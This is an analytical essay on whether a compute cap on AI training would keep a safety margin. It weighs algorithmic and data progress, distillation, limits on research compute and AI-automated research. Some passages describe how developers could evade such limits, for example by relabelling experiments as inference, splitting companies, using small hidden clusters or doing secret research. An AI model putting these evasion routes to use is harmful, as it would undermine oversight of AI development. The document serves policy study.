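The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs of under 10^17 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers this a serious weakness, because the dependence on scale could change at larger scales. The total is also sensitive to small errors in the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Better settings for the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale them.

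Other omissions could make scale look less important than it is. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x, but Tillman cites two studies in which it grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The paper also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. This method has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Tillman expects it to work better at larger scales, because a weak model succeeds too rarely to learn much, but nobody has measured how the compute it saves changes with scale.

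Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from released models. Between the first and last periods in their data, the training compute of the best-performing model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. They infer that progress at the frontier could slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate. However, they compare only two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. If the leading model had used its compute more efficiently, scale would have explained less of the improvement.

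There is also evidence that progress does not depend strongly on compute. Ho observed in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained a frontier model, DeepSeek-V3, in 2.8 million chip-hours even though export controls limited its access to high-end chips. This shows that a developer short of compute can still make progress, although DeepSeek could learn from work that companies with more compute had already done.

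Any slowdown might also come too late to help. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth does. That estimate concerns limits on investment and chip production, which would be less abrupt than a cap. But if a similar lag applied, a cap revised every two years would be due for revision before progress had slowed.

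### How much of the progress comes from data

A cap on FLOP does not stop developers from improving their data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explains much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Millidge compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, which performs far better despite a nearly identical design and training method. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and benchmark-like questions. Millidge bases the claim on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

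Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han later ran such a test, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public data set, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction errors on different data sets are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

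With the 2025 recipe and data together, efficiency improved by 1.57x per year, or about 15x in total. That is well below the 44x expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined individual changes. This experiment comes close to measuring how fast efficiency could grow under a cap, because it holds compute fixed while recipes and data improve. At 1.57x (0.2 OOM) per year, a margin of 3 OOM would last about 15 years.

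However, Patel and Han warn that such small runs miss any gain that appears only at scale. Patel and Han also left out AI-written data, expert demonstrations and all post-training, where they think many recent gains arose. Better recipes may have contributed more than their 3.7x suggests, because many solved problems that had prevented developers from training larger models at all. But better filtering may matter less to large models, which can make use of poorer text. Tillman cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until using all the data works best.

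A comparison with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, gives a similarly modest rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), Steven Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests dividing the saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware better, 5x from learning algorithms and 8x from data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40x over seven years, or 1.7x per year. The division is a guess, Byrnes has never trained a language model, and GPT-2's abilities are far below those that would concern negotiators.

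Data alone may not explain the higher estimates either. Ho notes that several studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models that had learned from other models' output. But if better data accounts for much of the rate of progress, stopping compute growth will slow progress less than the LSTM experiments suggest.

### Whether a shortage of data would slow progress

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that if trends continue, sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers will train models on roughly all the available public human text. They would reach that point slightly earlier if they overtrained their models, using more text than is optimal for the model's size. Developers do this because smaller models are cheaper to run.

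This forecast assumes that training runs keep growing, which an effective cap would prevent. Since the Chinchilla study, the usual recommendation has been about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens at that ratio. Patel and Han report that some frontier models use up to 100 times the recommended ratio. A run at the cap would then need about 18 trillion tokens, and that requirement would not rise each year as it does when runs keep growing.

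Under a cap, the shortage that matters is therefore of better data, not more text. Most of the data sets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering that collection repeatedly must eventually stop helping. Forethought describes a related limit, the "human-quality ceiling". Until now, developers have improved data mainly by finding good human work or paying experts to produce more. To train models beyond the level of the best experts, they would have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow progress when models pass the ceiling, but not to stop it.

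Synthetic data, meaning data written by AI models, only partly solves the problem of scarce data. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) warns that synthetic data lacks the variety of human language. According to Forethought, training on synthetic data alone often gives worse results than training on a mixture that includes human data. Patel and Han consider the value of synthetic data an open question, but they expect the main source of progress in pre-training to stall if that value turns out to be limited.

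Reinforcement learning offers another way past the data limit. Developers build environments, such as copies of websites or programming tasks with automatic tests, in which a model can practise and a program can check the result. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can learn to do better than any human example. Forethought thinks the shortage of good web text held progress back in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Reinforcement learning uses training compute, so under a cap developers would have to divide their compute between it and pre-training. Millidge doubts that experts can build an environment for every valuable skill without great expense and delay.

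Data limits therefore give some reason to expect slower progress, but not to assume a particular reduction in the rate. People who warned about a shortage of text did not anticipate how much reinforcement learning would help, and anyone forecasting progress to set a cap could make the same mistake about the next technique.

### Distillation without larger teachers

Under a cap, developers would still distill small models from large ones trained before it, but no one could legally train a larger teacher. Byrnes thinks distillation from successively better teachers is the main reason small models have improved so quickly at a given running cost. If so, a cap would remove part of what drove past progress.

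In the earlier example, danger begins at 10^27 FLOP and the cap is 10^24. Suppose the largest existing model used 10^26. Distillation could help a run at the cap match that model, a saving of 2 OOM. If the compute needed to match it fell 16x per year, Scher's median for catch-up progress, this would take about 20 months. The dangerous capability would still be one OOM beyond that model, and the catch-up rate would not show how long the last OOM would take.

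However, an old teacher model can still produce better training data, because models often do better when they spend longer on a problem. A student can then learn to reach the same answers more quickly. Forethought expects AI systems to create better data in this way. Most of the extra compute goes into running the teacher, which a cap on training compute does not limit unless it counts compute used to produce training data. Distillation could also let a student match its teacher using only part of the permitted compute, and developers could use the rest for reinforcement learning. Students may therefore surpass an old teacher, even if doing so takes more compute than imitating it.

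### Whether catch-up rates apply to capabilities no model has reached

A capability that no model has reached yet will probably take longer to fit under a cap than catch-up rates suggest, because those rates come from developers who could learn from an existing model. Mertens and colleagues support this with their finding that the compute needed for modest scores fell by a large amount, while gains at the frontier came from using more compute.

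The evidence for a large correction is weaker. Excluding distilled models barely changed Ho and colleagues' 2025 result, but should have lowered the estimate sharply if distillation were the main reason for fast catch-up. The test is imperfect because some of the remaining models may also have learned from larger ones.

Frontier progress could even be faster than catch-up progress if, as Scher suggests, extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier. Ho and colleagues' main estimate of 6x per year uses k = 0.168 for the effect of extra compute. If k were half that at the frontier, and better algorithms and data still added 0.297 units of capability per year, their equation would give a rate of about 34x per year.

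Whether k falls that much is unknown. Returns to compute diminish steeply when measured by prediction error, but Scher is unsure how far this applies to performance on practical tasks. Algorithms might also add less than 0.297 units per year once developers have no larger models to learn from. Halving that gain as well would bring the rate back to about 6x. It is reasonable to expect slower progress on capabilities not yet reached, but the size of the slowdown depends on k and the yearly gain from algorithms, and no one has measured either under a fixed limit on compute.

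## Would a cap slow progress by limiting experiments and research?

Researchers need compute to test a new training method before anyone can rely on it. In the formula for how long a margin lasts, t = m/g, the progress rate g does not depend on the cap. But if the cap leaves researchers with less compute for experiments, g could fall, and a smaller margin would then last just as long.

Whitfill and colleagues describe this link with a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. Let A be the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute, and E be experimental compute, which researchers use to test methods before the final training run. How fast A rises depends on E and on A^(1−β), where β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

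Suppose an agreement freezes E when progress is running at 10x per year. If ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), progress continues at 10x per year and uses up a margin of 3 OOM in three years. With β = 0.5 the same margin lasts about 27 years, and with β = 1 it lasts more than 400. These values of β are illustrative. The model also assumes that only compute limits research, so it cannot show whether AI systems working as researchers could make up for a shortage of compute.

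### What different limits restrict

A limit on single training runs has the least effect on experiments. Developers can run as many experiments as they like, provided each one stays below the limit. Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that the final training run uses only about a tenth of an AI company's research and development (R&D) compute, though this figure comes mainly from one laboratory in one year. A limit on runs would not reduce the other nine tenths, and it might free more compute for experiments, because developers could use the chips that would have trained a larger model.

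A limit on total experimental compute gives each developer a budget. Peter Barnett of MIRI gives the example of 10^21 FLOP per month in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Regulators could enforce it by supplying the compute from central data centres or by building counters into chips.

A limit on hardware restricts how fast a developer can compute. Barnett's example allows five H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. Researchers can partly get around such a limit by running their chips for longer. Eight H100s running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

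Governments could also restrict research directly, by forbidding work on certain methods however little compute it uses.

### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett's paper catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the models. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original publication, including ablations. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The method of training a model to predict several tokens at once took the most compute, 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP.

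Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers did not need to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case up to about 480 H100s.

Among the other innovations, the FLOP used in development grew by 2.53x per year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x), and the speed of the hardware grew by 2.14x per year. Cheaper chips, at about 1.3x per year, explain only part of the increase.

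Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. Limiting total FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. He therefore concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Barnett marks 13 of the innovations as mathematically equivalent to older methods. These mostly save time or memory, so they make a permitted run quicker or cheaper but do little to reduce the number of operations a dangerous model needs. The other 23 matter more for a margin measured in FLOP. The table uses the figures in his appendix to show how many innovations fit under different limits on the total FLOP used to develop each one.

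| Limit on total FLOP | All 36 innovations | The 23 that change the calculation | The 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 23 | 8 |

A limit of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed half of all the innovations but none of those from 2024. The overall figure of "about half" therefore understates how much a strict limit would have excluded by the end of the period. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have excluded none of the innovations.

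Barnett projects that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that need more than negligible FLOP, the median will need a total of 10^24 FLOP. Caps at these levels might then slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on each training run would take longer to slow progress, because Barnett's totals usually cover many runs.

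The published figures leave out failed experiments, preliminary work and later studies that confirmed a method at larger scale. If each innovation took ten times as much compute in total as its published figure, every row of the table would apply to a limit ten times higher, and a budget of 10^22 FLOP would have excluded all eight innovations from 2024. The catalogue also omits post-training and the internal methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which may need more compute or less than the innovations it lists.

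On the other hand, the researchers in Barnett's data had little reason to save compute. Under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take little compute to develop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. Such algorithms would do the most damage to a compute cap, because they would raise what a permitted run can achieve.

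### Methods that work best at scale

Barnett's count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor refinement, so a cap could slow progress more than the count implies if the most valuable methods need the most compute to develop. To examine this, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent innovations, which give similar gains at small and large scales, from compute-dependent ones, which give large gains at large scale but little benefit, or even harm, at small scale.

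They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs. They used published results to estimate gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, in which a model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The gains from the compute-independent innovations were much smaller, at 1.7x for rotary position embedding, which encodes word order, and 1.67x for layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range.

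Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, estimates in a piece for Epoch AI about the results that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He infers that restricting hardware would slow progress by making major advances harder to find and confirm. The compute-dependent share is smaller on the logarithmic scale used for the margin. If the gains above multiply, compute-dependent innovations contribute 2.8 to 3.6 OOM and compute-independent ones 0.45 OOM, so the compute-dependent share is 86% to 89%. This is close to the 88% that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes to two scale-dependent changes.

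The team's own experiments are weaker evidence. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured how quickly each variant reached the prediction error of an unmodified model. In the smaller model, sparse attention and multi-query attention, a memory-saving method, were only 0.52x and 0.67x as compute-efficient as the unmodified version. In the larger model they nearly matched it, at 0.96x and 0.93x. The improvement with size is in the expected direction, but neither method saved compute at either size.

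The compute-independent methods did not behave quite as expected either. By definition, their gain should have stayed about the same across model sizes, but layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention (a faster way to run the attention calculation) together gave a gain of 3.5x in the smaller model and only 1.8x in the larger one. We can infer little about runs of 10^24 FLOP from two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two, and the team could not afford to test larger models.

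Researchers may not need much compute to discover a method, even if it helps mainly at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that compute-dependent innovations often first appear in small experiments. The Transformer produced the largest gain in their study, but Barnett estimates that developing it would have taken no more than 10^20 FLOP.

In a related objection, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though very few training runs reach the frontier scale. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks experiments of this size are probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods, which gives companies with a lot of compute an advantage.

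Josephson's reply supports a limit on total experimental compute or hardware more than a limit on single runs. A hundred H100s running for a week perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below a cap of 10^24. Developers could also test any method in a run at the cap, and a method that helps only above the cap does not make permitted runs more dangerous. A limit on single runs therefore reduces the number of useful methods but does little to stop developers from finding them. A limit on total experimental compute would make the search harder, because a company allowed 10^25 FLOP of research per year could do at most ten runs at a cap of 10^24.

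### Proposals to limit research compute

Calero proposes a budget of this kind. Each company would face a hard cap on its yearly R&D compute and a tax that rises as it approaches the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole budget on one very large model. Companies that showed they could manage faster progress safely could earn a larger budget. Failed runs would count toward the cap, as would any other compute that a company controls and that benefits its R&D.

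Calero also describes how companies might evade these rules. A company could report experiments as inference (running finished models for customers) or split itself into several legal entities, each with its own budget. Inspectors could estimate R&D compute by subtracting inference from the company's total, but they would still have to verify the inference figure. Some uses, such as generating synthetic data, are hard to classify even when the company is honest.

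Limits on individual companies would not stop them from using published research or learning from one another, so Calero accepts that a cap on the whole field might be necessary. Calero also expects restrictions on R&D compute to help only in the medium to long term. If negotiators plan to revise the training cap after two years, much of the benefit could come too late to reduce the safety margin they need for those two years.

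AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes US regulation that would limit research compute indirectly, by requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities, although the proposal assumes that the safety research would contribute about as much to capabilities as that 5%. Auditors with access to the companies would check their chip use.

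These shares would cut experimental compute sharply at first, but if a company's total compute doubled every year, the compute in the remaining 5% would double too. To keep the progress rate low in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, regulators would have to keep reducing that share or limit the absolute amount. AI Futures Project does recommend adjusting the shares in response to measured capabilities.

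### Restricting the research itself

The MIRI draft agreement restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover work that would significantly improve general-purpose AI systems or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train them. They also cover methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted unless it advanced general capabilities.

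Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are normally a bad idea but are necessary here. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually even consumer computers could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden discoveries and about alternatives to today's neural networks that might need far less compute.

The draft supports the research restrictions with an approved list of techniques. Developers would have to submit the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check that the code uses only listed techniques. MIRI explains that the list would probably include only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, so developers could use newer methods in them without inspection.

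If inspectors could enforce the list perfectly, new algorithms would become a threat only once they lowered the danger level to 10^22 FLOP. In the earlier example, where danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, the list would raise the margin against new algorithms from 3 OOM to 5. If algorithms improved 10x per year, the margin would last five years instead of three. At 50x per year, it would last 2.9 years instead of 1.8.

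The list would do less to limit improvements in data, which had a larger effect than better training recipes in Patel and Han's experiments. Inspectors would see the data for monitored runs, but the draft would not stop developers from using data sets created after the agreement. MIRI expects the agreement to limit improvements in data only to some extent. MIRI also admits that large hidden clusters of chips would remain a problem, since their owners could ignore both the list and the cap.

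### What would justify a smaller margin

If progress is 10x per year, a cap revised every two years needs a margin of 2 OOM. To justify a margin of 1 OOM, a restriction would have to halve the fastest developer's total progress over those two years. That total includes gains from both algorithms and data, whether the methods are newly discovered or were already tested in private.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP on single runs is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress by restricting experiments, because none of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue used that much compute in total. A limit on R&D compute would have to cover the whole field, be far stricter than a limit on final runs, and stay strict as companies acquired more chips. A limit on hardware would have to be low enough that researchers could not compensate by running their chips longer. Research restrictions and an approved list could work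 with less control over compute, but inspectors would have to detect small groups and judge whether better data had become as dangerous as a new algorithm.

Small groups are the hardest to detect. The MIRI draft requires monitoring for clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Barnett gives hardware figures for 23 innovations, and researchers developed 16 of them with no more computing speed than 16 H100s provide. These cases are mostly older, and none of the innovations from 2024 has a hardware figure, so the share may be lower now. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, and a research group could divide its experiments among several small sites.

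Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping track of people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. They think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware could go unnoticed, especially if they worked on a different approach to AI.

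Secret research would probably be slower than unrestricted open research, because a secret group could not recruit freely or exchange results. It could still determine the margin if restrictions slowed open research even more. Suppose restrictions reduce open progress from 1 OOM per year to 0.2, while one secret group manages 0.5. Over four years, open research would lower the danger level by 0.8 OOM, but the secret group would lower it by 2 OOM for itself. A margin based on open progress would then be 1.2 OOM too small.

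If monitored training runs show slow progress after the restrictions begin, negotiators might not be able to tell whether research has slowed or is continuing in secret. The draft relies partly on these runs to show whether algorithms are still improving, but they may use only techniques on the approved list. A group with a better method would have good reason to keep it out of the monitored runs.

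## How much could AI-run research speed progress up?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that develop them. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress will speed up while a cap is in force, and a margin based on the earlier rate will run out too soon.

### Returns to research effort

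Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of the total research effort to date multiplies a technology's efficiency by 2^r, so algorithms become four times as efficient if r = 2 but only 1.4 times as efficient if r = 0.5.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. With r = 2, cumulative effort has to grow from 1 to 1.41 for the first doubling of efficiency and from 1.41 to 2 for the second. The second doubling takes 1.41 times as much new effort, but with twice the workforce it takes only 71% as long as the first. With r = 0.5, cumulative effort has to grow from 1 to 4 and then from 4 to 16. The second doubling takes four times as much new effort, so it takes twice as long even with twice the workforce. With r = 1,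 the new effort required and the workforce both double, so each doubling of efficiency takes the same amount of time.

Each OOM of progress takes 10^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long progress would take to use up a margin of 3 OOM if the first OOM takes a year.

| r | First OOM | Second OOM | Third OOM | Time until 3 OOM are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 111 years |
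| 0.8 | 1 year | 1.8 years | 3.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 8 months | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 2.0 | 1 year | 4 months | 5 weeks | 1.4 years |

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Tadepalli lists central estimates from earlier work: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision both include 1, so it is unclear from them whether progress would accelerate. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing, which may have inflated them.

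### A jump in speed, then compounding

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what could happen after AI fully automates AI research. In the model, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at a company. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the total amount of thinking rises 900-fold. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

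Progress would speed up by much less than 900x, because AI researchers working in parallel would duplicate some of each other's work and have to share compute for experiments. In a survey, five researchers' answers implied a 10x speed-up in software progress when they estimated the total directly, and 28x when they estimated its sources separately. A simple economic model gives 15x. Forethought uses a lower range of 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

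Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raises this to 4, because better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable and because the original figure leaves out post-training. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements should become harder to find. Each step involves judgement. Without the adjustment for post-training, the median would be about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

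Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. It defines a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from compute and software combined, which is about 1 OOM of effective compute, so three years of progress equals the 3 OOM margin in the worked example. If AI took over research completely on the day a cap began, and the gains applied equally to runs at the cap, the margin would have about a 40% chance of lasting a year and about a 40% chance of being used up within four months. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures.

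With Forethought's median values, most of the danger to a margin comes from the initial jump in speed. Because parallel work has diminishing returns, each OOM takes only about 11% less time than the one before, and progress starts to slow after a few OOM. A large jump can use up a margin even when r is below 1. If progress of 10x per year suddenly became eight times as fast and then slowed with r = 0.8, as in the table above, a 3 OOM margin would be used up in about nine months.

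Progress must eventually slow as software approaches its limits. Forethought guesses that these limits lie 6 to 16 OOM beyond the first AI systems able to automate research. It also uses an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, the same as the cap in the MIRI draft. If the comparison is fair, a permitted run could in principle produce a system that learns as much as a person, so negotiators cannot count on these limits to protect a margin of 3 OOM.

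### Whether a shortage of compute would hold AI researchers back

A large AI workforce would be of limited use if it had too little compute to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how well extra labour can replace compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for fixed compute by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits research progress no matter how many researchers there are.

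Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

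The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell relative to salaries, while the price of a frontier experiment rose as training runs became much larger. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and compute are complements, AI-run research can cause an explosion at fixed compute only if algorithmic improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

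The data are not enough to tell which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Calero uses an estimate in which the final run takes only about a tenth of R&D compute, which implies a very different ratio. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

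A training cap would also relax the constraint in the frontier-experiment model, which assumes that AI researchers need full-scale experiments. A company with 10^26 FLOP for research can run one experiment as large as a 10^26 FLOP training run. If a cap limits final runs to 10^24 FLOP, a full-scale experiment takes only 10^24 FLOP, so the company can run 100 of them with the same compute.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

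Two papers from autumn 2026 use recent data to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, breaks the loop into three links and multiplies their strengths:

(gain in algorithmic efficiency from research effort) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

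Each link compares proportional changes. The paper sets the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x per year. It sets the third at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of Ho and colleagues' capability scale, rise with compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

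The best available figure is lower, at about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive in 2026. In February 2025, the benefit was not clearly above zero, and Claude models had since gained roughly 16 ECI points. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure. According to the paper, even this is too high, because staff probably overestimated their gains. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

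That conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithmic progress is 10x per year, Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still grows 3x, the required gain falls from 15% per point to about 7%, below the estimated average of 9%. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would be 19% per point.

Tadepalli's October paper distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more tasks, so the AI workforce does not grow. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research effort exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency.

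Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5x per year while research staff grew about 2.4x, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he uses the growth in METR's time horizon and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting returns are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out experimental compute.

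In both papers, the estimated speedup depends heavily on how fast efficiency is already improving. None of Tadepalli's draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Faster progress therefore uses up the safety margin sooner and also makes acceleration more likely. A forecast that treats the present rate and the chance of acceleration as unrelated will give too little weight to the worst cases.

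AI might also speed up only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the algorithms it is good at improving and progress then stalls on the rest. It cites a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar limit at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. If AI did four fifths of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only five times as fast.

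### How much AI speeds up research today

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. Each month, it rated how much Claude did of 378 kinds of task involved in developing its models. In February 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request and a person approved the result. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives the share as 1% in March, 12% in May and 26% in August. As of August, AI had not fully automated any of the work. Claude helped produce the ratings, which exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task.

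OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents per human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

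These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. An agent can spend a day on an experiment nobody would otherwise have run, or on one that fails. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey the report relied on gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and its lack of detailed questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

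From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure the speed-up directly by interviewing Anthropic staff and examining the company's internal data and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR published the results on 5 November. According to Globaia's account of them, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. METR roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

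Part of the evidence is a faster rise in benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points per year on its version of the ECI before October 2025 and about 29 per year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times, which may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was catching up after falling behind in 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

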